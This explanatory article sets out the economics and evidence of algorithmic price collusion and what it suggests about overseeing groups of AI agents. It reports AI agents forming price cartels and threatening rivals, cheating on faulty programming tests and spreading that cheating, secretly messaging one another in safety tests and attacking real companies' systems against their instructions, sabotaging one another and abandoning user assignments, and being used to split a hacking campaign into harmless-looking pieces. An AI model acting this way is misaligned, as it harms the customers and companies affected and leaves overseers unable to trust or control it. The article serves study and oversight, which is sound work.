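# Countermeasures against algorithmic collusion and what they offer for the oversight of AI agents

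## How do pricing algorithms keep prices high without an agreement?

Algorithmic collusion occurs when sellers leave their pricing to software and end up charging more than competition would allow. A pricing algorithm is software that sets or recommends a seller's prices, using fixed rules, learning or a language model. Hotels and airlines have used pricing algorithms for decades, and petrol stations, landlords and traders on online marketplaces now use them too. Competition authorities worry that these algorithms can keep prices high even when the sellers using them have never spoken to one another. Economists and lawyers have proposed remedies ranging from testing the software in simulation to new penalties.

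AI agents raise a similar worry. These are AI systems, today usually language models with tools and memory, that act over many steps towards a goal. When many of them work side by side, they may act together in a way their owners, users or the public would reject. Whether a remedy designed for markets would help with AI agents depends a good deal on how the high prices come about.

### A market with four sellers

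The mechanism is easiest to follow in a small artificial market. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used one with four sellers to study language models as price setters, including models from competing providers in the same market. Each seller offers one product, makes it at a cost of 1.00 per unit, and picks its price at the same moment as the others, round after round. Customers compare the four offers and can also buy nothing. Seller i's share of the customers is

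q_i = exp((2 − p_i) / 0.25) / [ Σ_j exp((2 − p_j) / 0.25) + 1 ]

where p_i is the seller's own price and the sum runs over all four sellers. The exponential term measures how attractive an offer is, and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 reflects how different the products are; with a smaller number, customers would rush more readily to the cheapest seller. A seller's profit in a round is its price minus 1.00, times its share.

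Two prices serve as benchmarks. When all four sellers charge the competitive price, 1.33, none of them could gain by changing only its own price (game theorists call this the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game). The monopoly price, 2.05, maximizes the sellers' joint profit.

| Situation | Price | Share of customers | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four at the competitive price | 1.33 | 25% each | 0.0815 each |
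| All four at the monopoly price | 2.05 | 19% each | 0.2011 each |
| One seller undercuts while three hold 2.05 | 1.61 | 59% | 0.355 |
| Each of the three that hold | 2.05 | 10% | 0.10 |

The undercutting rows follow from the demand formula. When three sellers charge 2.05, the fourth earns the most by charging about 1.61, which triples its share of the customers and halves its rivals' profits. If the market opened for only one round, every seller would have the same incentive to undercut, and the price could not stay at 2.05.

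Researchers summarise such markets with a collusion index, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture. Here the index is (average profit − 0.0815) / (0.2011 − 0.0815), so sellers who earn 0.15 each score about 0.57. A low index does not always mean low prices, because profit also falls when prices rise above the monopoly level and customers leave. In four of the twenty markets that Lee ran with copies of one Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the price froze at 3.00. Each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, which made the index negative, even though customers paid more than a cartel would have charged.

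### When undercutting does not pay

Repetition changes the calculation, because rivals can answer. Suppose they see an undercut by the next round and respond by charging 1.33 from then on. Let δ be a seller's patience, the weight it gives to next round's profit relative to this round's, between 0 and 1. Write M for monopoly profit, C for competitive profit and D for the profit from the best undercut. A seller that holds its price earns M in every round, a stream worth M / (1 − δ). A seller that undercuts earns D once and C ever after, which is worth D + δC / (1 − δ). Holding is at least as good when

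M / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δC / (1 − δ)

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives the patience condition:

δ ≥ (D − M) / (D − C) = (0.355 − 0.2011) / (0.355 − 0.0815) ≈ 0.56

The numerator is what a seller gains by undercutting for one round, and the denominator is how far its profit falls once its rivals respond. At a patience of 0.9, holding the price is worth 2.01 and undercutting 1.09. At 0.4, undercutting is worth more, at 0.41 compared with 0.34 for holding. Economists call it tacit collusion when prices stay above the competitive level because sellers react to one another, without communication or agreement.

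The threshold depends on how quickly rivals notice an undercut, how long they punish it, and how many sellers there are. If the rivals need k rounds to notice, δ^k has to reach 0.56, so a delay of five rounds raises the required patience to about 0.89. If they forgive after two rounds of competitive pricing, a seller needs a patience of about 0.74. A single round of punishment deters nobody, since the undercut brings in an extra 0.154 and one bad round costs only 0.120. The threshold is lower with fewer sellers. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) puts it at about 0.40 for a two-seller version of this market.

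Most proposed remedies change one of these quantities. A marketplace can raise the gain from undercutting by steering customers to sellers who cut prices. Limiting what sellers can see of one another slows the detection of price cuts, and restricting how an algorithm may respond to a rival weakens the punishment. A disruptive entrant, or a requirement that sellers use different algorithms, changes the number or kind of sellers. Fines reduce the profit a seller can expect to keep from holding the high price. Tests and audits identify algorithms whose reactions make undercutting unprofitable, so that someone can change them, but do not themselves alter any of the quantities.

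Software makes the patience condition easier to meet, because a seller that can change its price every hour values the next hour's profit almost as much as the current hour's. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, also note that when rivals react quickly, a seller that undercuts them has very little time to benefit from the extra sales.

But the condition only describes when a high price can last, not how four sellers reach it. A very patient group can hold a price of 1.33 forever as stably as 2.05 or many prices in between, so one seller has to raise its price first and the others have to follow. Human sellers usually solve this problem by talking to each other, which is what competition law forbids.

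### Three routes to a high price

Pricing software can contribute to collusion in three ways. In the simplest, people form an ordinary cartel, agree on a price, and use software to apply it and watch for cheating. Clark and Ershov note that, according to reports by competition authorities, existing law already covers this.

In hub-and-spoke collusion, competitors coordinate through a common supplier, such as a vendor of pricing software, without needing to deal with each other. The vendor can coordinate its clients if its program collects data from all of them and sends recommendations back to each. Plaintiffs in the United States have accused the rent-software company RealPage of doing this.

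In the remaining route, each seller independently installs pricing software and tells it to maximise profit, and the programs arrive at high prices by reacting to one another, without a hub or a human plan. Clark and Ershov write that a seller's own decision to adopt such software would not breach the competition statutes of most jurisdictions, and that if the programs then collude tacitly, there is no explicit communication for an authority to find. Calvano and colleagues remark that their simulated algorithms "leave no trace whatever of concerted action".

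The law requires an agreement partly because communication is something authorities can prove. High prices can also result from rising costs or strong demand, so an authority can rarely be certain that collusion caused them, and it could never read the pricing rule in a manager's head. Calvano and colleagues add that authorities tolerated tacit collusion partly because they thought it extremely difficult for human sellers to achieve, and partly because good remedies were hard to devise. Algorithms weaken some of these reasons. They may collude more easily than people do, and an investigator can in principle obtain and run the code that contains their pricing rules. Some economists therefore want the law to examine the rule itself instead of looking for evidence of communication. Britain's Digital Competition Expert Panel was more cautious in 2019, writing that further evidence of algorithms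 coordinating on their own might make a change in the legal approach necessary.

Intent is no easier to establish. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, describe a merchant who does not want to collude and asks a language model whether it would lead him into a cartel. When they put the question to GPT-4, the answer was no. But when the same model set prices in their experiments, it kept them well above the competitive level.

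### The evidence

Calvano and colleagues made autonomous collusion a serious subject with experiments on Q-learning, a simple learning method from 1989. They placed two Q-learning programs in the two-seller version of the market above, with 15 possible prices. Each program kept a table estimating the long-run profit from charging each price in each situation, where a situation was the pair of prices charged in the last round. With 225 situations and 15 prices, the table had 3,375 entries. After each round, the program revised one entry by blending the old estimate with the sum of the profit it had just earned and the discounted value of the situation it had reached. It chose prices at random at first, then gradually experimented less and relied more on the price with the best estimate.

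The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session when neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds, which took about 850,000 rounds in a typical setting. Across settings, the average collusion index ended between 0.70 and 0.90. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four (the match with the patience threshold is a coincidence).

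Following the economist Joseph Harrington, Calvano and colleagues call high prices collusion only when a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains them. To test for this, they forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and in most cases both returned to the old level within five to seven rounds. The forced undercut lost money overall in more than 95 per cent of cases. Patience also mattered, roughly as theory predicts. When they lowered it to 0.35, below the two-seller threshold, the index dropped to 0.16, and the coarse price grid alone could account for most of what remained.

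These results are now mainly of historical importance. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the field, found little evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices, and few sellers could wait through 850,000 rounds of costly experimentation.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence from an actual market, German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public authority. The researchers had prices for every station in the country from 2016 to 2018 but no record of which ones used pricing software, so they inferred it from changes in behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three measures changed abruptly within four weeks: how often it changed prices, by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals. Most of these changes came in mid-2017, when the software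 became widely available. Because well-run stations might both adopt early and earn more, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict adoption at the station, rather than simply comparing adopters with the rest. They assumed that headquarters' decisions were unrelated to one station's local fortunes.

Margins did not change significantly at stations without a local competitor after they adopted the software. In markets with two stations, margins rose by about 38 per cent if both adopted it but did not change if only one did. The published version, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), finds the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rise only if all three adopt. This is hard to explain by better demand forecasting alone, since a lone adopter would profit from that too. In the two-station markets, the rise began only about a year after both stations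 had adopted. Stations there also became quicker to respond to a rival's price cut with a cut of their own, but there was no similar change in how they responded to price increases.

The petrol data do not show how the algorithms led to higher prices. Clark and Ershov, who both worked on the study, say that nobody knows whether neighbouring stations were running the same software. Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted software from a single vendor, a2i Systems. Some of the effect may therefore be closer to hub-and-spoke collusion than to independent programs arriving at high prices separately, and the remedies for the two differ.

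Pricing agents built on language models do not need the long training period. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in the two-seller market. Every round, each agent received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It did not know the demand formula and could communicate with its rival only through prices. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and contained nothing about cooperating. In 42 runs, 21 with each of two versions of the instructions, prices settled above the competitive level. The first version included a reminder not to undermine profitability, and the second included a remark that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. The first led to clearly higher prices and close to monopoly profit. A merchant could easily write either sentence without thinking about competition law. In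 a revised version of the paper, the result also holds for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

To look for a cause, Fish and colleagues also rewound runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Its price rose on average by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. So the wish to avoid a price war, at least as the agents write it down, contributes to the high prices. The agents punished price cuts only mildly. With the more profitable instructions, an agent cut its price by about one cent in the next round for every ten cents its rival had cut, far less than the return to 1.33 that the patience condition assumes.

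### Is the simulated collusion real?

Sceptics accept that the simulated prices are high but doubt the explanation. Calvano and colleagues themselves noted that a program may instead charge a high price because it has never properly learned that undercutting would be profitable. Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that insufficient exploration can produce outcomes that merely look collusive. A program that stops experimenting too early keeps whatever price it happened to hold. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel challenged the evidence that programs punish undercutting. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), they showed that a rival's price can drop and recover after an undercut, and the undercut can lose money, even when the programs follow no scheme of reward and punishment. A proper test would have to check every possible deviation, which they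 managed only for programs choosing between two prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso applied that check to the 15-price market. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs, switched learning off, and first reproduced the original result, finding that a one-round undercut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of the pairs. Then they forced a program to raise its price. The rival cut its price much as it did after an undercut, which would be strange if the cut were a punishment. In nine pairs out of ten, the frozen programs returned to the same prices from every possible starting point, so they would have recovered from any disturbance.

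In the most damaging test, which concerned incentives, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held each program's rules fixed and computed the best possible plan against them, which could involve undercutting repeatedly and anticipating the reaction. This plan beat the existing behaviour by 17.5 per cent on average. In all but one of the pairs, there was a profitable way to undercut that the programs had never found. Calvano and colleagues had reported average losses of only 0.2 per cent from imperfect play, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that figure as covering single steps away from the usual behaviour, not whole plans.

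In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues maintain, against the sceptics, that programs which explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that algorithms more advanced than Q-learning reach collusive prices much faster, and that in some runs each program's strategy is a best response to the other's, which the sceptics had found missing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso limit their own conclusions to table-based Q-learning in one market. The German stations also behaved differently from the simulated programs, in that they reacted more sharply to price cuts and no differently to increases. That looks more like retaliation, although an ordinary competitor matches price cuts too.

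The evidence for language models is mixed. In Lee's market, copies of Gemini and of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cut their prices after roughly half of new undercuts in the early rounds, but after only about one in five once prices had settled. They were still charging high prices at that point, with little to stop a rival from taking their customers.

The evidence so far favours the sceptics' view of Q-learning, but the question remains open for the systems that sellers are now adopting. Customers pay the same whatever keeps the price high, so *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any price above the competitive level. The choice of remedy, however, depends heavily on the cause.

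If punishment keeps the price high, then slowing the detection of price cuts or banning retaliatory pricing rules should lower it, as the patience condition implies. These measures would do little if the programs have never tried a profitable undercut. In that case, an investigator who searches the code for threats may find none and wrongly clear the software. More experimentation by the algorithms would help, as would an entrant that does undercut, and an authority could still monitor the prices themselves. The problem may not correct itself through sellers abandoning software that earns less than it could, because a seller whose program has never tried the better plan has no sales data showing what it is missing. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) also disputes the premise that high prices without threats must be a sign of bad software.

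The sceptical reading also strengthens the case for separating programs that have learned together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs, with learning turned off, the collusion index, which they measure on prices instead of profits, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. When Calvano and colleagues had earlier done the same with learning left on, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then regained most of that drop in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken.

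## What undesired coordination has been observed among AI agents?

A pricing algorithm can do little except choose a price. AI agents can also send messages, write software and hand each other work, so a group of them can go wrong in more ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to coordinate their actions, as when two drivers both want to let an ambulance through but pull over to different sides of the road. In a conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where people do not want them to, such as in a market.

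Collusion in this sense requires cooperation, but it does not require intent or rivals who stop competing. Undesired coordination is a broader term that also covers agents doing the same harmful thing at the same time without cooperating.

Undesired coordination can come about in three ways. Agents may coordinate because they benefit from it, like sellers who hold a high price because undercutting would earn them less. They may copy one another, even if no agent gains from the others doing the same. Or their behaviour may be correlated, meaning that they act alike without reacting to one another, because they share a model, training or prompt. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes agents that influence each other as they interact from agents that share weaknesses because they run on the same model.

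A remedy for one cause of coordination may do nothing about another. Making joint action less profitable should discourage agents that coordinate for gain, but not agents that imitate others. Hiding agents' work from each other would stop the imitation, but copies of the same model would still act alike.

### Agents that coordinate because it pays

The example closest to a cartel comes from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a set of experiments published on 13 August 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In one experiment, three to eight agents competed as sellers. Each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit.

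Economists call this a Bertrand game. In the textbook version, the goods are identical and every customer buys from the cheapest seller, so competition pushes the price down to about 10 and profits to about zero. If n sellers share the monopoly profit equally, each gets 1/n of it, but a seller that undercuts the others by a penny gets nearly all of it for one round. The patience condition is then δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, so four sellers need a patience of 0.75, compared with 0.56 in Lee's market, and eight need 0.875. High prices should therefore be harder to sustain here.

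When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. They had formed an ordinary cartel, with a written agreement that an investigator could read.

Anthropic then removed all direct channels, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but the evidence is weaker, because competing sellers in the textbook game would also end up charging identical prices, and Anthropic does not report how far above 10 the agents' prices were. The GPT-4 agents of Fish and colleagues are better evidence that agents can coordinate without communicating, because they had no channel and still settled above the competitive price.

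### Agents that copy one another

The most thorough study of copying, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), examines cheating at programming. It reports 17 preregistered experiments on six advanced models and about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests. An honest agent could submit code that failed the faulty test or report the fault, while a cheat wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

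When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. This was not a cartel, because an agent gained nothing from its teammates' cheating.

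The agents may have taken the accepted cheat as permission, or they may have learned from it how to pass. Vaid finds support for both explanations. Adding one line to the record to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Catching a cheat is evidently not enough if other agents can still read it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

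Some agents cheated even when working alone. When their instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, and with an empty team record, 4 of 68 did. A remedy aimed only at contact between agents would not address this cheating.

Vaid tested how far one agent's cheating would spread in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, none of it labelled "accepted", and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheats rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent. In the smaller teams, warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents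 copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one recorded as accepted.

It is less clear how long the habit lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70 per cent, against 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record). The difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, and in the large networks every agent followed the rule on the second problem. Behaviour also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but about four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results show much more about how cheating spreads than about how often it would begin in a working system.

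Agents also follow majorities. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of agents running the same model, each holding one of two opinions. One agent at a time saw what all the others thought and chose again, with no memory of earlier rounds. Across nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

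P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where m is the first opinion's lead, from −1 when nobody holds it to 1 when everybody does. The model's own leaning is h, and β measures the pull of the majority. Take β = 2 and h = 0.1 as an illustration. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses the first opinion 60 per cent of the time. If nine in ten of the others hold the second opinion, that falls to about 6 per cent, so the group stays on a side that its members would not have picked by themselves.

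With Google's Gemma 3 27B, a group could get stuck like this on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs. In one case, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50. The group changed its opinion and kept the new one after the 35 were removed. But the agents had no task and nothing at stake, so an agent with a job to do might resist the change for longer.

### Agents that act alike without contact

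Copies of one model often make the same choice before they have seen anything from each other. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time to build a computer game, 18 of them gave their code branches the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic lists this under conformity, although the agents were not following one another.

The tendency that produces harmless coincidences of names can also defeat a plan that depends on agents choosing independently. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked four agents running the same model to decide, without communicating, whether to participate in an activity. The group's loss was (f − 1/3)², where f is the fraction that participated, so the group did best if a third took part. If each agent participates independently with probability 1/3, the average loss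 is (1/3 × 2/3) / 4, or about 0.056. If each still participates a third of the time but all four always make the same choice, the average loss is four times as large, about 0.222.

Each prompt also contained an identifier, a long random number irrelevant to the task. When the four agents had different identifiers, their losses were close to what independent choices would give. When they shared one, groups running GPT-6 Sol were unanimous 91 per cent of the time and groups running Gemini 3.8 Flash 88 per cent. Independent choices would have been unanimous 19 and 22 per cent of the time. The loss rose to 0.21 and 0.19 respectively. Both models tended to participate when the identifier fell in the lowest third of its range, so agents with the same identifier tended to make the same choice. Instructions to choose randomly and independently reduced unanimity only to 61 and 69 per cent. Checking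 the agents one at a time would not have revealed the problem, because each participated about as often as it should.

Shared errors also reduce the value of a second opinion. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the forecasting errors of agents running the same model. If the errors of N forecasters correlate at ρ, together they are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Ten copies of one model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation between different models was 0.40, so ten different models are still worth only about 2.2.

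Correlated behaviour and coordination for gain can be hard to tell apart. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name, for example, a letter or a city. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching an unseen partner, and others were rewarded for differing from one. Even without a reward for matching, copies of a model agreed more often than people did. With one, they agreed 72 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for people. When rewarded for differing, they still agreed 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people.

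So the models responded to incentives, but their baseline rate of coordination was already high, and they were much better at making the same choice than at making different ones. This offers another explanation for why Anthropic's sellers matched prices to the penny. Identical agents may settle on the same price because it is the obvious choice to all of them, and if that price is high, they can keep it there without communicating or threatening retaliation. Changing what they can see of one another would then have little effect.

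Some field evidence is consistent with this, though it concerns people rather than AI agents. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) finds that small investors trade more alike when ChatGPT is available to them.

### Incidents during safety testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, on tasks that each agent was supposed to do alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to exchange messages, divided up the work and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An independent investigation by the research institute METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files and that roughly 700 had directly attacked Hugging Face, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

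Cooperation offered these agents something they could not get alone, since 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. But they also adopted goals from one another. One agent recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems but carried on after another agent told it to go ahead. The incident therefore fits both coordination for gain and copying, although other agents saw what was happening and refused to join in. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were meant to work together.

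Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a smaller case on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One agent publicly offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents used what it had left behind, which helped with the task.

The agents in both incidents acted on real systems, but they were being tested with some protections switched off. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The incidents show that agents can coordinate against their instructions even when nobody has designed an experiment to provoke it, but they don't show how often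 deployed agents do this.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, Anderson argues that a group of agents can lack the safety properties of its members. His clearest example is a real spying campaign from 2025, in which human hackers had Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces that other Claude agents carried out. The hackers had set the agents up to work together, so removing the agents' own reasons to coordinate would not have helped.

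Anderson also expects failures to affect many agents at once. Bad behaviour may spread from agent to agent, or something in their shared environment, such as a company's common code, may affect each of them separately. Cutting communication between agents would interrupt only the agent-to-agent spread. He therefore recommends monitoring a group with a model that differs from those in it, ideally one from a different model family.

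He cautions that the OpenAI incident is limited evidence that agents copy each other, because those that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat and so may have been unusually receptive to what they read there. His suggestion that rogue groups will drift towards more ambitious goals is more speculative. An agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit help, but he notes that the OpenAI agents stuck to the modest aim of passing their tests.

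### Conflict and useful cooperation

Keeping agents apart also creates problems. In an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in a real deployment, Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began sabotaging each other's work and locking each other out. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end.

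The agents reached truces after they worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and explained their own, so a ban on communication could have prolonged the fighting. But the truces did not always give users what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned their assignments.

Anthropic also tested cooperation on a task where it was welcome, finding security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. A group of 45 agents running Mythos Preview, with a shared forum, found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The group used about four times as much computation (27 million tokens, or units of text, against 6.5 million) and could search anywhere, while the separate agents were assigned areas. Within those areas, the two methods were about equally efficient, but the group found only 12 of the 21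 flaws that the separate agents found. The cooperating agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

Developers will want to train agents for this sort of teamwork, but Anderson thinks training them to take orders from other agents may make them too ready to adopt a group's goals, as OpenAI suspects happened in July. Training them to compete carries a different risk. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses, Claude agents formed cartels and threatened their rivals.

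## Can testing in simulation show whether an algorithm or agent will collude?

Competition authorities usually investigate collusion after customers have overpaid. They could examine pricing software earlier by running a copy in an artificial market and recording the prices it charges. Developers can likewise test AI agents in a simulated business or workplace. These tests can take place before the software goes into use or at intervals afterwards.

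Such tests would matter most if the law examined the pricing rule itself, as some economists want. The law would prohibit rules with certain properties, and a seller would be liable if its software followed one. The obvious one to ban is a rule that rewards rivals for high prices and punishes them for low ones. Pricing software can perform useful tasks such as estimating demand or adjusting to costs without trying to influence what rivals charge, so a well-drafted ban might stop collusion without restricting those tasks. To enforce the ban, an authority would have to find out which rule a program follows. It could read the code, or feed the program chosen inputs and record the resulting prices.

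### Reading the code and choosing the inputs

An investigator can check a simple program by reading its pricing rule. Suppose two sellers can each charge only a high or a low price, and each seller's program bases its price only on the last round. The whole rule then has four entries, one for each possible situation, and the investigator can see at once whether the program responds to a rival's low price with a low price of its own. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues distinguished 225 situations, which a computer can still check easily. But the investigator needs the table the program has learned, because the source code contains only the learning procedure.

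A neural network has no such table. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules, and a language model's behaviour also depends on its prompt and notes. A universal collusion detector is also mathematically impossible, because no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever behave in a given way. It is still possible to check a finite table.

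Input testing can be done without understanding the program. The tester holds costs and demand fixed, lowers only the rival's past price, and measures how far the program's price falls and how long it stays down. The tester can try only a sample of the possible inputs, because an agent that sees the last ten rounds of a market with two sellers and 15 possible prices could face 225^10 histories, or about 3 × 10^23. A program that keeps learning may also have changed since it charged the suspicious prices, and the tester can run the earlier version only if the seller kept it.

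Even a program that clearly reacts to a rival's price cut may not be colluding, since competitors match price cuts too. If a test flags 80 per cent of collusive programs and 10 per cent of competitive ones, and one program in twenty is collusive, only about 30 per cent of the flagged programs will be collusive.

The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), a background note for competition authorities, lists techniques for investigating algorithms in general, with and without access to the algorithm or its data.

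| Technique | What the investigator does | Access needed? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User survey | Asks users about their experience | No | Memories are unreliable |
| Scraping audit | Collects data from a website automatically | No | Small changes to the site can break the tool |
| API audit | Queries a platform through its programming interface | No | The interface may not provide the right data |
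| Sock-puppet audit | Sends in programs that pose as users | No | They only approximate real users |
| Crowd-sourced audit | Gathers data from real users as they browse | No | Each platform needs its own tool |
| Code review | Reads the code or a plain-English version of it | Yes | It reveals little about how the program interacts with its surroundings |
| Black-box testing | Observes inputs and outputs in normal operation | Yes | It does not explain why the output changes |
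| White-box testing | Uses knowledge of the internals to design inputs | Yes | It covers only the inputs tried |

Techniques that use access to the algorithm are usually more effective, but the OECD considers them better suited to detecting misconduct by one company than collusion. Unless somebody has programmed an algorithm to collude, examining it on its own may reveal nothing, because the high price comes from several algorithms reacting to one another. The tester therefore has to run them together.

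### Forcing one seller to undercut

The four-seller market from earlier, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05, can serve as a test. The tester sets the costs, the demand and the information each seller receives, then chooses the rivals, which might be copies of the program under test, other vendors' products, or simple programs that match the last price observed. The tester runs the market until prices stop moving and saves a copy of its entire state.

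Suppose prices have settled at 2.05. Starting from the saved copy, the tester forces one seller to charge 1.61 for a single round, then hands control back to its program. A second copy runs undisturbed for comparison. The undercut earns the seller an extra 0.154 in that round. If all the sellers then charge 1.33 for two rounds, it loses 0.120 in each. At a patience of 0.9, those losses are worth 0.9 × 0.120 + 0.81 × 0.120 ≈ 0.205, so the seller loses about 0.05 overall by undercutting.

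How far the rivals cut their prices helps distinguish punishment from ordinary competition. According to the demand formula, a rival responding to a price of 1.61, with the other two sellers still at 2.05, would earn the most, 0.25, by charging 1.50. At 1.33 it would earn only 0.22. A program that cuts to 1.33 is therefore giving up profit, which looks like punishment, although a program that expects the other two sellers to cut as well would also go below 1.50.

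The tester should also force a price increase and compute the most profitable plan against the rivals' frozen rules, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did. If the rivals cut their prices after an increase too, or if that plan involves undercutting, the threat of punishment probably isn't what keeps the price up.

The tester should also report the price level, whatever the reactions look like. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) trained pairs of programs and found that many of them colluded, but they found no credible threats (punishments that are in the punisher's own interest to carry out).

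### How rivals and prompts change the result

Luo and colleagues mainly tested whether a program that had learned to collude with one partner would also collude with a new one. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning programs in a two-seller market. They sorted the programs by how well they colluded with their training partner and how well they withstood a rival that exploited them as fully as possible. They then matched programs that had not trained together and let them adapt at various speeds for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

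Pairs of programs that had trained together reached a collusion index above 0.80 with little or no further learning. When the programs had not trained together, the result depended on which kind each seller chose. Luo and colleagues found combinations in which neither seller would gain by switching to another kind. The index was about 0.70 in one and about 0.50 in another. When one seller had a cost of 0.8 and the other a cost of 1, collusion did not last, because the lower-cost seller did better with a competitive program. Calvano and colleagues had reported an index of 0.76 with even more unequal costs, but their two programs had identical settings.

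Testing a program only against its own copy could therefore exaggerate the danger in a market where sellers have different costs and software. Testing it against tougher rivals than it will meet in practice could understate the danger. A tester can try many combinations of programs, but three sellers choosing among ten programs can produce 220 of them, even before costs vary.

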